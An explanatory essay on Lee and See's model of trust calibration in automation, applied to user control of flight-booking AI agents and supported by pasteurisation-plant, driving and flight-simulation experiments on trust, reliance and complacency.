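# Lee and See's model of trust calibration and staged user control of AI agents

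## What Lee and See mean by calibrated trust, and where a user can step in

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. People who trust a system too much leave it alone while it is failing, and those who trust it too little do by hand what it would have done better. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from a review article that John Lee and Katrina See, then at the University of Iowa, published in the journal *Human Factors*. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) combined studies of autopilots, plant controllers and navigation aids with a larger literature on trust between people. From these it developed a model of how trust forms, how it affects what people do, and when it matches the system's abilities.

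Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. They open with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. These are cases of misuse, which means relying on automation where it cannot do the job. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and gave up the benefits these might have brought. This is disuse, which means rejecting capabilities that automation does have.

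People can fail in either of these ways when they use AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that take actions on a user's behalf, such as searching websites, editing files or paying for things. Booking a flight is a useful example because the task is familiar and a mistake costs money. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), four companies, including Mastercard and the travel-technology firm Travelport, announced on 12 November 2026 that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight with a major airline. This was a demonstration, not yet a public service. A day earlier, however, Campbell (2026) reported in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* that United saw security risks in such agents and possible breaches of federal transport and aviation rules.

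### From belief to reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They count as an agent anything, human or machine, that acts on the world for someone else, so the definition covers AI agents. Trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Letting an AI agent buy a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon with a saved card, for example, takes far more trust than asking it to list flights there out of curiosity.

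The most widely used definition of trust at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), made it an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others defined it as a behaviour, the act of putting oneself at risk. To sort out these definitions, Lee and See borrow a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances allow. Suppose a traveller believes that an agent got her last two bookings right. She feels, on balance, that it will serve her well, and this attitude is trust. She then intends to let it book her next trip. Reliance is only the final step, when she either lets it book the trip or doesn't.

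Workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk and self-confidence combine with trust to form the intention to rely on a system, and people sometimes rely on one simply to find out how it behaves. Time pressure and mistakes in setting up the system can then affect whether they act on that intention. Lee and See give self-confidence the most attention. Operators who are sure of themselves and have little trust in the system tend to keep manual control, while unsure operators tend to use the automatic controller. In one study, a car navigation aid's errors lowered drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

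The flight example shows the role of perceived risk. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, quotes Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, as saying that the "trust bar" rises sharply once people are committing their own money. Jordan's company sells booking technology and the conversation was part of a sponsored series, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement. In the model's terms, the traveller may trust the agent as much at the payment page as she did during the search, but the risk is now higher and the same amount of trust is no longer enough for her to rely on it.

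Reliance is therefore a poor measure of trust. A user who accepts an agent's booking may trust the agent, or may be in too much of a hurry to check it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) use the same definition of trust in their survey of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, and observe that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance.

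### Performance, process and purpose

The beliefs behind trust draw on three kinds of information. One is performance, which is what the system does now and has done in the past. For the flight agent, it is whether earlier bookings were for the right day and airport, at the agreed price. Performance always relates to particular goals, so it is specific to tasks and situations. A good record of booking short return trips is weak evidence that the agent can book a journey with four stops.

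Process refers to how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. A traveller might know that the agent queries live fares rather than a stored list, or that it filters by arrival time before comparing prices. Lee and See expect people to trust automation when they can understand its methods and those methods seem able to achieve the goal in the current situation.

Purpose is why the designers built the system, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. An agent that a company commissioned to enforce its travel policy might return the same itinerary today as an agent that an airline offers to sell its own seats, but a different one next month. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own and reflects those of its designers. They add that people readily attribute motives to machines with human traits such as speech. An agent that chats pleasantly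 about the traveller's holiday encourages people to do this, whatever its designers intended.

People rarely have all three kinds of information, so they fill the gaps with inferences, which can be reasonable and still wrong. The traveller sees a run of good bookings (performance) and concludes that the agent must be checking the airline's live inventory (process). She sees that it always lists the cheapest fare first and concludes that its makers want to save her money (purpose). She can also reason from purpose to performance. If she knows that a company built the agent for business travel, she can guess that it puts arrival times first, and then estimate how well it will do on a trip with a fixed meeting.

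A traveller's trust in an agent can suffer in two ways. Correspondence is poor when what she inferred about the agent does not match what she then observes, as when she thought it checked live fares but the price jumped at the payment page. Coherence is poor when the bases of her trust conflict with one another, as when the agent advertises itself as working for travellers but keeps proposing the airline with the highest commission. Research on managers suggests that a clash between stated intentions and actual conduct is particularly damaging. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases but is fragile when it rests on one, which Lee and See use to explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and brittle in others.

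Trust can begin with any of its bases. Between people, it often starts from predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other's motives. With automation the order can reverse, because a new user usually has a description of what the product is for but no record of its performance. Most people are in this position when they first use an AI agent.

### Trust plotted against capability

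Lee and See graph a person's trust in automation on the vertical axis against the automation's capability, which they also call its trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal, and calibration is how close a person's trust is to that line. Trust above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

The same graph shows resolution, which is how finely trust separates higher from lower capability. Resolution is good when a range of capability on the horizontal axis maps onto an equal range of trust on the vertical axis, and poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Suppose an agent gets 60 bookings in 100 right, and 95 in 100 after an upgrade. A user who would have guessed 75 before the upgrade and 80 after it has noticed that the agent improved but greatly underestimates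 by how much. She overtrusted the old version by 15 points and now distrusts the new one by 15. Because these errors average to zero, an average over many occasions can make bad calibration look fine.

Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts particular functions or modes to different degrees, and low when one general impression covers the whole system. A traveller with high functional specificity might let an agent search fares unattended but watch it closely when it handles a refund. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes as the system's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next, and low when trust reflects only the long-run record. In the conversation that Mills reports, Jordan named delayed and rerouted flights as the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. If that is right, an agent is less capable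 on the day of a storm, and a user with high temporal specificity trusts it less that morning instead of waiting for a missed connection. Both kinds of specificity matter most for a system whose reliability varies with the task.

The graph is hard to fill with data because it puts trust and capability on matching scales. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire score and capability with a success rate, and these numbers don't show which trust score matches which success rate, so the diagonal can't be placed. Wischnewski and colleagues started with more than 1,000 papers and ended up with 96. They kept a study only if it assessed trust in some way, at least defined how capable the system was, and compared the two. An experiment that showed only that explanations raise trust did not qualify, because nobody can judge whether the rise was deserved without knowing the system's capability.

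### The loop between trust and what the user sees

Lee and See's main claim about change over time is that trust and reliance form a closed loop. Trust affects whether a person relies on the automation. Reliance determines much of what she observes, because an unused system produces no evidence about itself. Her observations change her beliefs, which in turn change her trust.

Small differences at the start can grow large in such a loop. Lee and See imagine two operators who differ slightly in their inclination to trust. In the flight example, one traveller is just willing enough to let the agent book a weekend trip. It goes well, so her trust rises and she lets the agent book the next trip too. The other traveller is not quite willing, so he books by hand and learns nothing about the agent, and his trust stays the same or falls. After a year, the two hold very different attitudes to the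 same software, though neither was unreasonable at any step. The loop helps explain why people often settle into fully automatic or fully manual control and seldom stay between the two.

People monitor a system less often when they trust it highly, so they miss occasional faults and their trust can keep growing despite them. For example, a user who no longer opens confirmation emails will not find out that the agent has been paying for checked bags she never brings. People who start out expecting perfection may also stop using a system altogether once they find that it makes mistakes.

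Trust also falls gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after the repair. An equation from plant-control experiments describes this pattern. Poor temporal specificity acts like a delay in the feedback loop. The user keeps reacting to the agent as it was some time ago, so her reliance swings back and forth.

### Planning, execution and the grades of involvement

With an AI agent, a user can do more than choose whether to rely on it, because the agent's work usually falls into parts where the user can step in separately. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studies an agent that makes this division explicit. The agent first writes a numbered, step-by-step plan, then takes the main steps in order and turns each into one action, such as a call to a flight-booking service with the route and date filled in. One task was to book a morning flight from London to Amsterdam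 for the next day and a return flight that night. Other agents alternate between planning and acting and revise as they go, but their work can still be described in terms of these two stages.

At each stage, the user's involvement can range from none to doing the work herself. Five levels cover most of the arrangements designers use.

| Grade | At the planning stage | At the execution stage |
|---|---|---|
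| None | The agent plans out of the user's sight | The agent acts out of the user's sight |
| View | The user reads the plan but cannot change it | The user watches the steps, or reads a record of them |
| Approve | The user accepts or refuses the plan | The user allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it |
| Edit | The user adds, deletes, rewrites or splits steps | The user corrects a proposed action |
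| Take over | The user writes the plan | The user chooses the action and its details, or performs the step by hand |

The interface that He and colleagues built covers several of these. During planning, a user could add, delete, edit or split steps. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into a single action, so if a step asked for two things, the agent could miss one of them. During execution, the user saw each proposed action before it ran and could let it proceed, send written feedback and get a new proposal, or override it by picking an action from a list and filling in the details.

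Staged control means setting the two columns of the table independently. A traveller might edit the plan and then let the agent run, or ignore the plan and approve only the payment. Older scales tend to move both together. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), graduated levels of automation began with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and a recent descendant classifies AI agents by the user's role. That descendant, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), distinguishes five roles. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator edits the plan directly, shares out the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant comments on the plan and the work in progress, and the agent makes the changes. An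 approver can see the plan but gives no feedback on it, and steps in only when the agent is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer reads activity logs and has an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues also argue that the choice of role is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still ask before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow, simple task. Users who calibrate their trust by treating frequent requests for permission as a sign of incompetence, or silence as a sign of mastery, are therefore making an inference that the design doesn't support.

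The Travelport demonstration is at the "approve" grade of execution. According to FinWave Japan, the user approved a specific itinerary and amount before payment, and a Mastercard system tied that approval to the transaction. A payment that did not match the approval would not go through, and any further purchase needed a new approval. This check confirms only that the agent buys what the user agreed to. The user still has to judge whether the flight is a good choice, using only what the agent has shown her.

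*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a more general way to describe what a user can observe. It is a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Lee and See take four types of automation from it: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A flight agent does all four when it fetches fares, compares them, chooses an itinerary and pays. Planning is mostly decision selection, since the plan fixes what the agent will do and in what order. Execution includes information acquisition and analysis as well as action implementation, because the agent fetches and compares fares as it carries out the plan.

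The four types of automation differ in how much a person can observe without relying on them. A traveller can check the list of fares that the agent has fetched against the airline's own site and learn something about the agent, even if she then ignores the list. She cannot check payment this way, because automation that implements actions shows its behaviour only when somebody lets it act. User involvement brings some information into the loop earlier. A displayed plan, or a permission prompt (a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it), lets the user inspect what the agent intends to do before she relies on it, although she cannot yet see the result.

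### What the model predicts

Taking part in an agent's work gives the user both control and information. Control may improve the outcome whatever she thinks of the agent, but only information can improve the match between her trust and the agent's capability. Lee and See's model therefore predicts that involvement will calibrate trust, provided that what the user sees differs between good and bad work and comes in a form she can absorb.

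A plan can easily fail on the first condition. "Search morning flights, choose the cheapest, pay with the saved card" reads the same whether the agent will pick the right date or the wrong one. By viewing, approving or even rewording the plan, the user learns that the agent has a sensible method, which is process information, but not whether it will carry the method out correctly. If she infers performance from process, as people do, her trust goes up for good and bad runs alike. The studies that Lee and See review give reason to worry about this. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Concrete, well-organised presentation raises trust, so a neatly numbered plan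 is likely to raise it too.

Watching execution works better here in principle, because the user can compare the details of a proposed action with her request. If she asked for Tuesday and the booking form shows Wednesday, she can catch the error. But she has to know what to compare, and some faults don't appear on the form, such as the agent's failure to find a cheaper flight.

The second condition concerns how users process information about a system. Lee and See hold that people do this in three ways. They may reason analytically, judge by category and rule of thumb ("programs from this company are fine"), or react with feeling when something confirms or violates their expectations. Analysis is the most demanding, and feeling has the strongest influence on the other two. They argue that information must also be presented in a form that suits the way people process it. A forty-line record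 of an agent's actions meets the first condition but may well fail this one.

Later work supports the caution. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because of information overload. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged approvers rubber-stamp actions they have not considered. Wischnewski and colleagues say that when a user grows passive, cooperation with a system turns into delegation to it. The agent is then working alone in practice, even though the screen still shows a person in control.

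In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, of Arizona State University) argue that information about purpose, process and performance will not sustain good teamwork between people and AI in the long run. Complex work involves uncertainty that no display removes, and too much information can tire people into handing both the task and the feeling of responsibility to the machine. They want designers to attend to responsivity, the ability to anticipate what the other party needs and respond usefully as situations change. Their criteria for assessing responsivity were still preliminary and had not been tested on human participants, so their proposal is hard to compare with Lee and See's. Chiou and Lee agree that operators need the right information at the right time. They dispute whether calibration is sufficient, so the two conditions above can still be necessary.

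By the same reasoning, Lee and See advise designers to show a system's past performance and how it depended on the situation. Designers should also reveal intermediate results in a way operators can understand, simplify the system's methods where possible, and explain its purpose in terms of the user's own goals. Training should cover how reliable the system is and which circumstances change that. Human-like features such as a synthetic conversational voice need careful evaluation, because they can raise expectations that the system does not meet. Most agent interfaces with a plan and a row of approval buttons follow the advice about intermediate results, but neither the plan nor the buttons show how often the agent has got this kind of task right.

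The first instruction on the list is to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". Under the model, trust should rise when the agent is doing well and fall when it is not. If editing a plan makes people trust an agent more, that is an improvement only for agents they had trusted too little. A general drop in trust is equally ambiguous. It brings an overtrusting group closer to the diagonal on average, but if trust falls by the same amount for sound and faulty bookings, users are no better at telling them apart.

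User involvement also complicates measuring trust, because a user who corrects the agent's work changes what she is judging. After she fixes the date on the booking form, she has good reason to trust the booking, but the agent's mistake is a reason to trust it less. A study that measures only her trust in the result will miss any change in her trust in the agent.

Lee and See argue that making automation more capable sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, and that people cannot calibrate their trust in automation they don't understand. They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which people can trust to the right degree. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system is sometimes the better choice.

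## Trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of what Lee and See say about how trust changes over time comes from experiments with a simulated milk plant. John Lee reported four of these in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), and published related papers with his supervisor, Neville Moray. Muir and Moray reported two more in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. A user faces much the same choice when deciding whether to take over an agent's execution or hand it back.

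### The plant and its faults

The plant has to heat raw milk enough to pasteurise it without burning it. Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's version and described it in a 2020 University of Tsukuba thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump moves milk from a storage vat to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, cooler milk goes round again, and hotter milk goes to waste. Operators try to pasteurise as much as they can while keeping the storage vat at around 500 litres, because the plant shuts down if the vat runs empty. They control the steam by hand. They can either type in flow rates for the pump or switch it to automatic mode, which matches the pump to the flow of milk into the plant.

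Following the original design, Jieun Lee put faults in the pump and the display. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10% too much every time, or an amount that varied at random around the target. The display showed the flow accurately, 10% too high, or with random error. Combining these gave nine versions of the plant. Twelve male students, a larger group than the original's, trained for at least eight sessions and then ran each version four times. After every run they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how far they trusted the pump, how well they could predict it, and so on. The software measured reliance separately by recording how long the pump spent in automatic mode.

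### Trust lags behind the fault

John Lee's first experiment included both transient and continuous faults. Both kinds affected trust gradually, over several trials. Lee and See add that trust fell and then recovered when a fault passed. When a fault continued, trust kept falling until operators understood it and learned to work around it. Operators still ended up trusting a repaired controller less than they had before it failed.

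A first-order differential equation fits this pattern. In the equation, a fault has its largest effect immediately, and that effect then fades exponentially. The time constant measures an operator's temporal specificity.

Lee and See report that the time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. That is high for human behaviour, but according to John Lee's dissertation, the model combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's individual bias, so trust alone explained a smaller share. The figure also measures how closely the model matched operators' use of the three automatic controllers, not whether they were right to use them. In a further experiment, the model still worked under different faults, and the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

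### Self-confidence as a rival to trust

The model has to include self-confidence because operators compare the automation with themselves, and they seem to favour themselves in this comparison. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disturbed the plant in ways that undermined manual control. Very few operators switched to automatic, and they kept manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. However, operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. If users of AI agents behave the same way, someone who has taken a task back from an agent may keep doing it herself for longer than her results justify.

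Lee and See cite an analysis of the plant data which found that operators' trust in a controller was independent of their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. A user can therefore stop relying on an agent because she has become better at the task, without trusting the agent any less.

It is less clear how closely reliance follows trust. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust in the automation and use of it. In Jieun Lee's replication, the correlation between trust and time in automatic mode was only 0.31. That figure pools 36 ratings from each of nine people, after Lee excluded three who had let the plant crash. Three of the nine used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump, so the correlation largely reflects differences between people rather than changes within each person. The split fits Lee and See's observation that people tend to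 settle at one extreme or the other.

The replication's participants also kept the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s, and that these students may have lacked confidence in a manual task they found hard. If the second explanation is right, heavy use of the automatic pump reflects self-confidence more than trust. In a US Army report on aviation, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) also describe the match between reported trust and actual use of automation as unclear.

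### A simple update rule

A simplified rule shows how slow-moving trust and manual takeover combine. It is only an illustration, and not the equation that John Lee fitted to his data:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (observed performance − old trust)

Trust and performance both range from 0 to 1. After each session, the user's trust moves toward the controller's performance in that session by a fraction *k* of the difference between them. Her trust therefore equals the last session's performance if *k* is 1 and never changes if *k* is 0.

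Suppose *k* is 0.25, the controller gets 90% of its settings right, and the user's trust is also 0.9. A fault then cuts the controller's reliability to 0.5. After one faulty session, her trust falls to 0.9 + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.80. The fault lasts four sessions before an engineer repairs it.

The table shows this for two users. One watches the controller throughout. The other believes she could get 70% of the settings right by hand, so she takes over once her trust falls below 0.7, and from then on she doesn't see what the controller would have done.

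| Session | Controller's reliability | Trust of the user who keeps watching | Trust of the user who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 (takes over) |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 5 (after the repair) | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

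The user who keeps watching is badly calibrated for most of this period. She overtrusts the controller by 0.30 after the first faulty session and distrusts it by 0.21 after the first good one. But her trust always moves towards the controller's reliability, and is within 0.01 of it after twelve good sessions.

The trust of the user who takes over stays at 0.67 indefinitely, because the rule has no new observations. During session 4 she still overtrusts the controller, but this does no harm because she isn't relying on it. After the repair, she keeps doing the job by hand at what she believes is 0.7, while the controller would do it at 0.9. If she had rated her own skill at 0.6, she would never have taken over, since trust only falls to 0.63 even for someone who sees the whole fault. Her trust would then have recovered along with the other user's, so a small difference in self-confidence has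 produced a lasting difference in trust.

The rule leaves out several findings about trust. It gives good and bad sessions equal weight, whereas Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. If a system starts badly and then improves, people still trust it less than its later record deserves. Some studies found that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain level, but their estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) offers a fuller mathematical model of how an operator's preference changes over a series of choices between automatic and manual control.

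The rule also predicts that trust will recover completely in anyone who keeps watching, so it can't by itself explain why trust didn't fully recover in the real experiments. Lee and See suggest, as one possible reason, that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automatic controller at work. Giving more weight to failures than to successes would also slow recovery, and the plant results don't show how much each factor contributes.

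If their explanation is right, it matters a great deal for staged control, because a user who takes over execution completely stops getting evidence about the agent. Approving actions avoids this. A traveller whose agent has twice booked the wrong date could go back to booking by hand, or she could have the agent fill in each booking form and wait for her approval before it pays. She then loses only the time it takes to reject a wrong form, and she can see from each form whether the agent got the date right, so she'll find out if its makers fix the fault.

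When an agent needs approval to act, the user still misses some evidence, because she never sees the consequences of an action she refuses. She also has to look at the approval form to learn from it, and Muir and Moray found that operators checked the automation less when they trusted it more, as did John Lee. She is therefore likely to learn the most from approval just after a fault, while she is still suspicious, and less as her trust returns.

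### How far distrust spreads

A fault in one of the plant's automatic controllers did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component of the plant. People can therefore achieve good functional specificity without special training in trust.

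Any sign of incompetence in a component reduced operators' trust in it, even when the plant's overall performance was unaffected. This loss of trust is miscalibrated unless the harmless error is a symptom of something worse.

Distrust may be harder to contain in this way with an AI agent. The plant's pump and heater appear on the screen as separate machines with separate readings. An agent's search results and payment requests may appear in the same chat window, in the same style, so the user can't easily tell whether they depend on the same components. Lee and See say that functional specificity depends on the information people receive and on what they are trying to do, so we shouldn't expect the plant result to carry over to an interface that hides the parts.

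Operators also seem to have distinguished between a controller's poor results and faults in how it worked. In one of the pasteurisation studies that Lee and See review, participants rated the system separately on performance, process and purpose. Changes in the system's performance mostly affected the performance ratings, while whether there was a fault had the most effect on the process ratings.

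### Predictable faults

Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. Operators can correct for a constant fault. If a pump always delivers 10% too much and the operator wants 50 litres a second, she can ask for about 45.5. People will also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This trust can be well calibrated, because the operator is trusting the pump together with her own correction.

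Jieun Lee's replication supports only part of this. Random errors in the display reduced average trust to about 75 out of 100, compared with 83 for an accurate display. Faults in the pump itself had no significant overall effect on trust. Trust even rose over successive runs with the randomly faulty pump, unlike in the original study. This may be partly because the random fault was mild. Participants scored 95.1 on average with it and 90.8 with the constant fault, and they told the experimenter they cared about their scores.

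Another reason may be that they didn't understand what was wrong. Nine of the twelve noticed errors but could not say how faults in the pump differed from faults in the display. A fault that is regular in the software is still unpredictable to an operator who hasn't spotted the pattern, so a designer who wants users to work around a known weakness probably has to tell them about it.

The replication also weakens the evidence that the bases of trust develop in a particular order. Muir and Moray's participants seemed to trust the automation first on faith, then for its dependability, and later for its predictability. Lee and See used this result to argue that trust in a machine can start from its purpose. For Jieun Lee's participants, the best predictor of trust at every stage was dependability, meaning how far they could count on the pump to do its job. But ratings of the three bases were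 so closely correlated at some stages that a regression could not reliably separate them, so neither finding is secure.

### The same pattern in automated driving

Results from simulated milk pumps are a narrow basis for a general account of trust. Jieun Lee cites several driving studies in which trust recovered fully after a fault, including one by Johannes Kraus and colleagues (2019) at Ulm University. They ran two experiments in a driving simulator with a car that could drive itself on a motorway, and repeatedly asked participants to rate their trust in it from 1 to 7.

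In the first experiment, with 31 people, trust rose steadily as long as the car drove without error. For one group, the car then malfunctioned: it gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This group's average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the next stretch of automated driving. By the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as the group without a malfunction did.

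Trust also fell and recovered in Kraus and colleagues' driving study, as it did in the plant, but the drivers' trust recovered quickly and completely. This difference would be expected if recovery depends on seeing the automation work. The drivers took manual control for a short time and then went back to automated driving, so they saw the car working again, whereas plant operators could stay in manual control. The comparison can't prove this explanation, because the car's malfunction was also a single event with mild consequences.

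The car sometimes asked the driver to take control because it had reached the limits of what it was designed to handle. The first request briefly lowered trust. After a second request, late in the drive, trust fell in both groups and had not recovered when the experiment ended. Only one more measurement followed, so trust may have needed longer to recover. The requests lowered trust even though the car was working as designed. Users may likewise trust an agent less when it recognises its limits and stops to ask for help.

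The second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of advance warning. Kraus and colleagues told some participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and let them experience the emergency stop during practice. When the malfunction came, trust barely fell among these participants, from 5.75 to 5.67, but dropped from 5.60 to 5.13 among those who had not been warned. This agrees with the plant finding that people tolerate faults they know about. But the two groups had only 12 and 11 members, and the researchers tested for a drop in trust in each group separately instead of comparing the two drops.

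Neither experiment shows whether the drivers' trust was calibrated, because nothing links a score of 5.7 to a particular level of reliability. Drivers were right to go back to trusting the car as before if the malfunction was a rare accident, but doing so was overtrust if the sensors fail whenever a white truck passes.

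## Ten minutes of manual control in a flight simulation

People who are busy with other tasks often miss the failures of automation that usually works. To address this problem, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants in a flight simulation do an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, then gave the task back to the automation. Afterwards, these participants caught more of the automation's failures. Manual control was less useful to plant operators, who stopped seeing how an automatic controller performed when they took over from it.

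### Complacency

Aviation researchers call this problem complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, cite the definition NASA uses to classify aircraft incidents: a lack of vigilance based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It covers both a belief about the system and a failure to watch it. Experiments have mostly measured the failure to watch, by counting what people miss.

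Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They ran two experiments with 40 people in total. In the multi-task experiment, participants did three tasks on one screen in each of four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four engine meters.

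The 1992 report gives the details of this experiment, which had 24 participants. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the meters shifted away from its normal position. When the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the meter within four seconds. When the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If nobody responded within ten seconds, the program reset the meter without an alert. A participant who was looking elsewhere therefore got no sign that anything had gone wrong, which is the worst case of Lee and See's feedback loop.

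For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of this group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, both groups faced the same number of failures.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every block after that, people with constant automation caught significantly fewer failures. The variable group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group, although the two had performed the task equally well by hand in training.

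The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of something when they first encounter it and each similar encounter reinforces that view. Automation that behaves the same way every time gives people no reason to reconsider their first view of it.

The report also found that, within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults in 16 detected about the same proportion of its failures as people whose automation missed two. This result bears more directly on calibration, since it shows no sign that people watched the automation more closely when it was less reliable. The subgroups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

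The effect seems to depend on people having other things to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had already found no complacency in people watching a single display. Forty students monitored a simulated radar screen for two hours. Half had an aid that warned of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, but it missed one conflict early in the session and one near the end. Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40.

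The aid slowed people down at first. Students who had it took 28.2 seconds on average to spot the first missed conflict, against 14.1 seconds for the others. By the end of the session the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, not a significant difference. The radar task also allowed more time than the flight simulation, since a conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds rather than ten. The experimenters told the students that backing up the aid was an important part of their job, whereas participants in the flight simulation were told to focus on the other two tasks while supervising the automation.

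### Giving the task back to the person

Adaptive automation moves a task back and forth between person and computer during the work. Its advocates hoped it would even out pilots' workload, preserve their skills and keep them involved. The worry was that people would perform badly each time they had to take a task back.

The 1992 report includes a separate experiment on this question, also with 24 people. Eighteen of them did the three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. With one task automated, people generally did better on the others, though the advantage faded with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance after people took the task back. Short spells of manual control therefore seemed to do little harm, at least in a simulation where everyone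 knew how to do the tasks.

The 1996 experiment tested whether such a period of manual control also made people better supervisors. Participants again did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand and supervised automated engine monitoring, this time over three 30-minute sessions. Parasuraman and colleagues compared two ways of deciding who should temporarily take over the engine task. In the "model-based" group, everyone did it by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the "performance-based" group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. For the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

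All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more during the last ten minutes of the second session and the 30 minutes of the third. The experiment ended there, so the benefit may have faded soon afterwards, and the design doesn't show how often a person would need to take manual control again.

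People selected for a bad score tend to do better next time even if nothing has changed, because part of the bad score was bad luck. This could account for some of the gain in the performance-based group, but not for the gain in the model-based group, because good and bad monitors alike had to take manual control there.

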